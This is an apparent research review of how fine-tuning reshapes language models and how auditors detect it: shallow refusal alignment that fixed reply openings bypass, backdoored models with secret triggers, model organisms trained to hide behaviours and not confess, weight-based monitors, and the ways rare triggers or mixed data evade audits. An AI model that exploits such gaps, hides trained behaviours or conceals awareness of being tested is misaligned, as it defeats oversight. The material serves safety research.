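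At the first reply token, the base model has only the prompt, which many kinds of text could follow. Later in the reply, both models condition on the same earlier text, which shows that an assistant is answering and whether it is helping or refusing. The base model learned in pretraining how such texts continue, so tuning changes its next-word predictions less at these later positions.

Qi and colleagues tested this by starting the base models' replies to harmful requests with fixed words. The table shows how often the finished replies were harmful.

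| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest of these openings, the base models were about as safe as the chat models, which gave harmful replies in 0% and 2.1% of cases without any fixed opening. Most of the difference in behaviour can therefore come from how the reply opens. The earlier experiments on refusal suggest that the chat model's opening is largely settled by the time the template ends.

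A short calculation shows why training can stop there. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training lowers the probability of the first token from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole reply becomes 500 times less likely, even if the probability of the rest given that token stays the same. But that protection disappears if something other than the model supplies the first token.

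### Exchanging openings between a base model and an RL model

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of how much a reply's opening matters. It compares Olmo-3-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths, with no SFT in between. When both models read the same replies, the KL divergence between them peaked at the first two positions and then dropped sharply, whichever model had written the replies.

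The team then had one model write the opening of each reply, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other model write the rest. Each combination answered 500 maths problems four times.

| Opening written by | Continuation written by | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 0.417 | 4,625 |
| Base model | RL model | 0.437 | 8,380 |
| RL model | RL model | 0.751 | 9,408 |
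| RL model | Base model | 0.777 | 6,831 |

When the base model continued an opening written by the RL model, it was at least as accurate as the RL model alone (0.777 versus 0.751). With standard errors of 0.013 to 0.015, that gap is too small to show that the base model continues better. The RL model did hardly better than the base model alone when it continued an opening written by the base model.

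The second row may understate how much the RL model's continuation contributes. Base replies often go straight to a short answer, and an opening that runs past the first blank line could already contain a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning also changed more than the opening, since the RL model wrote nearly twice as much as the base model after the same kind of opening, though the extra text improved accuracy little.

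In 99% of the RL model's replies, "Okay," followed the first blank line. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of opening with a full stop (which completes the prompt's last sentence), a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. Starting the base model's replies with this opening also gave an accuracy of about 0.78. "Okay" raised accuracy from 38% to between 69% and 71% when it started the first or second paragraph, but lowered it to between 23% and 30% when it started the third to sixth.

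Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the data from a late stage of pretraining, in which 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples open with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. Opening with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4% with the original data. So the base model had learned to link an opening word with careful reasoning before any reinforcement learning, and a different word could have worked as well.

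Wang and colleagues made the opening more likely by editing a single matrix, the output projection of the last feed-forward block. The edited base model was nearly as accurate as the unedited one with the opening fixed. By contrast, training only the last layer achieved little in the DPO experiments described earlier. A change in the last layer may therefore be enough when it only has to select an opening that leads to behaviour the base model already has.

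These results don't carry over to every chat model. None of the openings tried on Llama-3.1-8B worked. Olmo's chat version, which went through a full post-training pipeline, scored 92.1% on the same problems, and the fixed opening added only 1.6 points. The prompts differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but longer post-training seems to add abilities that a better opening alone doesn't bring out.

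### Shifts after SFT and after GRPO

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' categories to models trained on reasoning problems with either SFT or the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. They compared each model with the checkpoint from which its training started, which was not necessarily a pure base model.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
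|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

SFT shifted more than twenty times as many tokens as GRPO. Many of the words SFT shifted came from the wording of the training problems, such as "requested" and "allowed". The words GRPO shifted were more often words for calculation, such as "count" and "sum". Zhang and colleagues conclude that SFT also teaches the surface style of its data, while GRPO makes a few targeted changes to reasoning.

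The training runs differed in more than the objective. SFT used a learning rate five times that of GRPO and ran for about 1,500 steps, compared with 190 for GRPO, which also had a small KL penalty. SFT trained the model on replies from other sources, whereas GRPO trained it on its own replies. Any of these differences could reduce the number of shifts under GRPO, as the results on unchanged weights also suggest. The figures aren't broken down by position, so they don't show whether either method concentrates its changes at the start of the reply.

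The Olmo experiment shows that behaviour can change a lot even when few tokens shift. Directly after the prompt, the base model ranked the full stop with its blank line second on average, and it then ranked "Okay" first. The rank method would usually count the first position as marginal and the second as unshifted. Yet making this opening more likely accounts for most of a gain from about 42% to 75%. Rank counts are therefore a poor measure of reinforcement learning that promotes something the base model already does fairly often. KL divergence detects the change because it is calculated from the probabilities.

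### Training that changes the profile

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallow profile to gaps in the training data. People who write SFT examples rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, once nearly all of the model's replies to harmful requests open with a refusal, the later parts of a harmful answer rarely occur, so training does little to change how the model continues one.

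If this is right, adding examples of refusals that start partway through a harmful answer should spread the difference between the two models along the reply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came directly after the request; otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model had to learn to break off. They also trained on ordinary instructions paired with the model's original replies to preserve its other behaviour.

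This training greatly increased the KL divergence from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the share of harmful replies fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens in place it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate in a general comparison of reply quality dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The early peak in the original model therefore came from how its developers had trained it, and further training could change it.

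Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse, limiting how much fine-tuning could change the early tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples produced the largest loss and gradients at the first tokens, and so changed them most. When they strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens and weakly penalised changes to later ones, 4.6% of replies were harmful after fine-tuning, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. The penalty reduced the benefit of fine-tuning on one useful task, grade-school maths, where Llama's accuracy rose to 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma's accuracy was unaffected.

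Fu and colleagues aimed their training at the positions where a safety instruction makes a difference. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with such an instruction. The student wrote its own replies without the instruction, and training reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher at each token. They disagreed mainly at the early tokens, so the changes concentrated there. SFT on the model's own safe replies left a larger divergence from the teacher throughout the reply. However, this comparison favours the new method because it uses the same kind of divergence that the method trains the model to reduce.

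Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, deliberately place the change in a short passage before the reply. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then answer. In the simplest version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if the decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows. In a per-token KL analysis, the effect of training was concentrated in this passage.

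For Llama, the average share of safe replies on five tests with multi-turn conversations rose from 66.3% with the instructions alone to 90.4% after training. Refusals also rose on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 8.0% to 20.4%. Ma and colleagues describe a variant in which only the tokens up to the decision contribute to the gradient. The reply's tokens are excluded, but its content can still change because it follows from the decision and comes from the same updated weights.

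## Where should an auditor look, and what would that miss?

An auditor with both a tuned model and the model it came from should start with the first few tokens of ordinary text, the template tokens and the opening of the reply. When developers fine-tune a model on one narrow topic, differences between the two models at the first tokens of unrelated text often reveal that topic. Ordinary chat tuning leaves no trace this obvious, and a behaviour with a rare trigger may not appear on any prompt the auditor tries.

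### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave in a known, unusual way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 of them, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six on a game in which the model hides a secret word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

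The method needs none of the training data:

1. Run the models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training topic.
2. At the middle layer, subtract one residual stream from the other at each of the first five tokens, and average over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big)$$

3. Translate the average difference into words. The researchers gave the tuned model a prompt that repeats one token after another ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. They replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ and looked at which tokens the model predicted next.
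4. Add $\bar\delta_j$ to the tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which is known as steering, and read the replies.

For the model trained to favor cats, the likely next tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the training topic across the groups of model organisms. The average activations of either model alone produced far fewer relevant tokens.

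The researchers then gave these results to agents based on GPT-5, which had to describe what each model had been trained for. Some agents could also question both versions of the model. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
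| 50 questions, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

An agent can get a grade of 2 by naming the general topic of the documents, without finding out what is false in them. For documents about why Mercedes's productivity rose, "business strategy" would be enough. Still, an auditor who knows the topic knows what to ask about, and the agents with activation results found specific details far more often. With those results, even a weaker agent without extended reasoning reached a grade of 2 for 97% of models, compared with 12% when it could only ask questions.

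The first five tokens are a convenient place to look, but later positions, up to the 128th, also carried some information about the topic, though generally less. The most informative position varied between models. The translated tokens became more relevant in layers closer to the output, while steering worked best at the middle layer, so an auditor who reads only one layer would miss part of the evidence.

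The comparison also works with an older reference model. In another test on false facts, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original base model instead of the chat model from just before the fine-tuning, so the difference also included all of chat tuning. The traces were weaker, but the agent's grades hardly changed.

### Why narrow training leaves such strong traces

Minder, Slocum and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking at all times, even when it reads about something else. They tested this by restoring the original model's value along the direction $\bar\delta$ and leaving the rest of the tuned activation unchanged:

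$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{after}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions and $\bar\delta$ points along the first. An original activation of (1, 3) and a tuned activation of (5, 2) would then give (1, 2).

This made all three tested models worse at predicting their training documents, so the constant addition was useful there. On unrelated web text, the same intervention improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions, as the overfitting explanation predicts. Gemma 3 1B's predictions became slightly worse, but control directions had about the same effect. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had changed this model's activations so much that restoring any part of them does some damage.

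If a shared topic causes the trace, adding other topics should weaken it. The researchers mixed web text into the 40,000 documents about false facts. Even 4,000 web texts reduced the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agents no longer reached an average grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, part of the reduction came with weaker learning of the false facts. Learning weakened much less in the other two models.

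A behaviour can be strong even when its trace is weak. Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad-advice data shrank the traces, but the models still gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions. A developer who mixes data for ordinary reasons could therefore make a harmful behaviour harder to detect without removing it.

The method found almost nothing for chat tuning, which uses a very broad mixture of data. The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a public chat dataset in place of the unknown training data. Neither the translated tokens nor the steered replies clearly indicated chat tuning. The one possible exception was a group of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in Qwen3, but the researchers couldn't establish whether these were relevant.

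This result is consistent with the large changes at template tokens described earlier. The method looks for a constant shift that carries a recognisable topic, and chat data has no single topic. It also runs on web text, which contains no turn markers. Chat tuning may therefore change these models a great deal without producing a shift that this method can interpret.

Realistic fine-tuning on one domain seems to lie in between. Three image-and-text models trained on biomedical, food and satellite images showed weak traces of their training, but an agent given the activation results could still describe that training in some cases.

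### The main directions of the weight difference

Comparing activations requires text, and a behaviour that the text doesn't elicit may leave no visible difference. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, begin with the weights instead. For an activation $a$ entering a weight matrix, fine-tuning changes the output by $\Delta W a$, where $\Delta W$ is the tuned matrix minus the base matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this change into separate parts:

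$$\Delta W\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\,(v_i^{\top} a)$$

Here $v_i$ determines which inputs activate part $i$, $u_i$ is the direction that part adds to the residual stream, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. For each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions $u_i$ from the attention output projection and 20 from the last feed-forward matrix, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

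The monitoring method first runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction. It flags a later conversation if a token's similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range, then expands that range to include the new value.

The rate of false alarms has an upper limit. Suppose the monitor has seen $n-1$ ordinary conversations and a similar one arrives. The chance that the new one sets a record high for a given direction is about $1/n$, and the chance that it sets a record low is the same. With $t$ directions, the chance of any false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% with 1,280 directions would take 256,000 conversations, although fewer may be enough in practice because the directions aren't independent.

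The main test used backdoored models, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The table shows how many conversations containing the trigger raised an alarm, counting alarms raised during the reply.

| How the backdoor was trained | Conversations with the trigger flagged |
|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% for each |
| LoRA, a fifth type with several triggers | 66.7% |
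| Full fine-tuning, three types of trigger | 93.3% to 100% |
| Poisoned RLHF | 99.8% |

False alarms stayed below 1% throughout. The paper's summary gives a detection range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary conversations, so the monitor had probably already recorded their effects as normal. Detection was much better with different trigger words.

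The direction of a difference was a more reliable signal than its size. In five models with poisoned RLHF, a monitor based on the norm of the activation difference caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, while one based on weight directions caught at least 98.7% in each model. In one of these models, a single direction from layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without, whether or not the request was harmful. An auditor who examined only the late layers would have missed this direction.

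The same method worked less consistently on unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget a subject. Across three models, it flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about the forgotten material.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit three ordinary chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what those conversations had in common. They then checked some of the results against the models' behaviour.

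| Measure | OLMo 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions whose summary mentions emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Replies with emoji, on 50 suitable prompts | 26% | 50% | 6% |
| Directions whose summary mentions steps | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Replies containing "first", on 30 maths problems | 30% | 77% | 70% |

The audit correctly identified Qwen's tendency to use emoji, which Zhong and Raghunathan believe nobody had documented before. But the number of directions is a poor measure of a behaviour's strength. OLMo had fewer emoji directions than Llama but used emoji over four times as often.

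The number of directions on a subject doesn't closely match its share of the training data either. In samples of OLMo's public post-training data, 1.7% to 3.7% of examples concerned politics, but none of the directions did. Three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of examples. Zhong and Raghunathan recommend checking the model's behaviour before drawing conclusions, since training data on a subject may not be enough to change what a model does.

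### Comparing models from different developers

Sometimes an auditor has no base model to compare with a chat model, but has another company's chat model. The auditor can't subtract one model's weights from the other's, because the matrices differ in size and meaning, but can still compare the models with a crosscoder. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek reasoning model.

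Jiralerspong and Bricken counter the BatchTopK crosscoder's bias towards shared latents by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. The crosscoder rebuilds Llama's and Qwen's activations using only each model's own latents and the shared ones. In tests on artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but generally also produced more false positives.

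In Qwen, the comparison revealed a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering with it produced propaganda, and steering against it made the model answer questions about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. In GPT-OSS, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they hadn't known to look for. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

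Most of the latents reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so each needs checking. The latents found also varied across five training runs. The broad Party latent appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and more specific latents about Chinese politics in only two or three. An auditor who trains a single crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference by chance.

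This kind of comparison also can't isolate the effect of post-training. Llama and Qwen had different pretraining data, so a latent found only in Qwen could come from pretraining or post-training. Token positions are harder to compare too, because the models use different tokenizers and chat templates. Comparing a tuned model with its own base model is a better way to isolate the effect of tuning, although Jiralerspong and Bricken report that crosscoders can struggle to separate the differences between the two.

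### Do informative readings lead to successful audits?

An auditor can have useful information and still reach the wrong conclusion. In the test on image-and-text models, the agent often named the right subject after seeing the activation results, then lost track of it while questioning the models. It did about as well as agents without the results when it asked five questions, and better when it asked none.

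*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country. The models had also learned not to confess when asked directly. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under audit, so they needed no access to weights or activations. Models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations, and stronger training against confession made audits harder.

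This matters for the narrow fine-tuning results because 20 of those 33 models were trained on synthetic documents. Success on them may overstate how well an audit would work on a model trained on conversations, as chat models are.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) uses 163 models with planted biases to measure separately how relevant a tool's raw output is to the bias and how well an agent identifies the bias with that tool. Agents have 15 turns, and each request for an interpretability tool uses two. This is a fairer comparison than giving agents the readings without using any turns, since an auditor who examines activations has less time to question the model.

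Newer tools are designed to make activations easier to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines, and some succeeded without access to the training data. The tool also helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

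*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's shift towards safety work of this kind. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

### A search order

The following order is an inference from these separate experiments and the earlier results on depth and position. It is not a tested procedure.

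1. **Confirm the exact template.** Build the prompt with the model's own software, split it into tokens and number them. Different sizes of the same model may not share a template. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, found that the prompts of Gemma 4 12B and 31B end with four tokens that the two smaller sizes lack. These open and close an empty section for the model's thoughts, even with thinking turned off. The last prompt token is therefore a line break in the small models and a closing marker in the large ones.
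2. **Compare the weights by layer in relative terms.** Use the latest checkpoint from before the training in question, and keep attention and feed-forward matrices separate. The result is a guide to where to look first, not a reason to ignore the other layers.
3. **Compare activations position by position, on plain text and on chat prompts.** A difference that appears on both can't come from the turn markers alone. The first few tokens of any text often have unusually large activations, so absolute differences there aren't comparable with those at later positions.
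4. **Read the template tokens and the first reply tokens at middle and late depth.** Translate the differences into words and steer with them. Middle layers are better for steering, and late ones show more directly which words the change favours.
5. **Test any finding by exchange.** Run the chat model's late layers after both the base model's early layers and its own, as in Zhou's experiment.

Suppose an auditor with access to the base and chat versions of a 26-layer Gemma model suspects that chat tuning taught it to recommend a paid calculator in answers about maths. The auditor checks the template, compares the weights, and then runs both models on the prompt "What is Cramer's Rule?" At layer 13, the auditor measures the difference between the two models' activations as a share of the base activation's length.

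For a broad change such as chat tuning, most of that difference may have nothing to do with maths. The auditor can estimate the general part by averaging the difference over many prompts on other subjects, then subtract it:

$$r_i(x) = \delta_i(x) - \text{mean}_{x'}\,\delta_i(x')$$

Here $\delta_i(x)$ is the chat activation minus the base activation at position $i$, and $x'$ runs over the other prompts. Positions are matched across prompts by their role in the template. The figures below are invented.

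| Position | Difference | Left after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Question mark, plain text | 10% | 3% |
| Question mark ($n$), chat prompt | 15% | 4% |
| Marker that closes the turn ($n+1$) | 60% | 5% |
| Last line break ($n+5$) | 70% | 25% |
| First reply token ($n+6$) | 40% | 22% |

The closing marker has one of the largest differences, but almost all of it is the same for every prompt. The last line break is a better place to look, because a substantial part of its difference is specific to this question. The auditor would repeat the measurement on maths prompts where the chat model makes no recommendation, to rule out that this part is common to all maths questions.

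The next step is to translate the remaining difference into words at layer 13 and at a late layer such as 21. As in any comparison inside the reply, the auditor must give both models the same text. If the recommendation comes 50 tokens into the answer, the auditor should also examine the tokens just before it, because the opening may contain no sign of it.

Suppose the translation produces words about buying software, and steering with the difference makes the model mention the calculator in unrelated answers. The steering result shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. To test that, an auditor can restore the base model's value along that direction in the chat model. If the chat model then stops recommending the calculator but still answers the question well, there is much stronger evidence that it normally uses the direction.

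For the exchange, the auditor scores the calculator's name against a neutral alternative at the point where the recommendation begins. If the late layers raise the margin by 3.0 when they follow the chat model's early layers but by only 1.0 when they follow the base model's, two-thirds of their effect depends on changes in the early layers. The auditor should then repeat the position-by-position comparison in those layers, patching the question mark and the template tokens separately to see which positions carry the change at each depth.

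### What this search would miss

Rare triggers are the hardest case. If the model recommends the calculator only when a prompt contains a certain serial number, testing it with the Cramer's Rule prompt won't reveal this. Comparing weights helps only partly. The strongest directions may include the backdoor, but Zhong and Raghunathan interpret them by looking at the conversations that activate them most, and they point out that this can't reveal a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger. If a trigger occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. A monitor can raise an alarm the first time someone uses the trigger after release, which is one reason to keep monitoring a model that has passed an audit.

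Searching for new features misses behaviour that reuses old ones. The base model may already represent harm, flattery or a preference for a product, and tuning may only change when that representation affects the reply. A crosscoder would class that representation as a shared latent. The comparison in step 3 could still detect a change in how strongly it fires, but not a change in what later layers do with it. That change would appear only in later layers or in the output, so similar middle-layer activations don't rule it out. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly note that finding an exclusive latent in Qwen doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept, only that it has no matching direction for it.

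Small changes can also have large effects, as the single edited matrix in Olmo showed. An auditor who examines only the layers with the largest weight changes could overlook such a change, and a cut-off could exclude it altogether. Keeping only the 20 strongest directions per matrix could similarly miss a behaviour learned through many weak directions.

An auditor can also err by treating every difference as evidence of something hidden. Chat tuning alters nearly every tensor, and a search over thousands of directions, latents and positions will produce some that look suspicious by chance. It helps to decide in advance what would count as confirmation and to test the finding on prompts not used in the search. Running the same search on a chat model known to lack the behaviour would show how often the search produces false leads.

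The models in these tests were also fairly small, and many had a single planted behaviour. A commercial model has often gone through several rounds of training, so the auditor may not know which earlier checkpoint to compare it with.

Many auditors have no earlier checkpoint. Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking the main directions from the tuned weights without subtracting a base model's weights. This detected every backdoor in some models but did little better than chance in others. Tools that translate activations into text need only the model under audit, but they can't show whether a representation came from pretraining or tuning.

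Auditors who can reach a model only through a website or API can't use any of these comparisons. They can only prompt it, which did best in *AuditBench* but depends on its replies revealing something. Lindsey expects replies and written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If replies do become less informative, outside auditors would have to rely on developers to inspect the activations or give them access.
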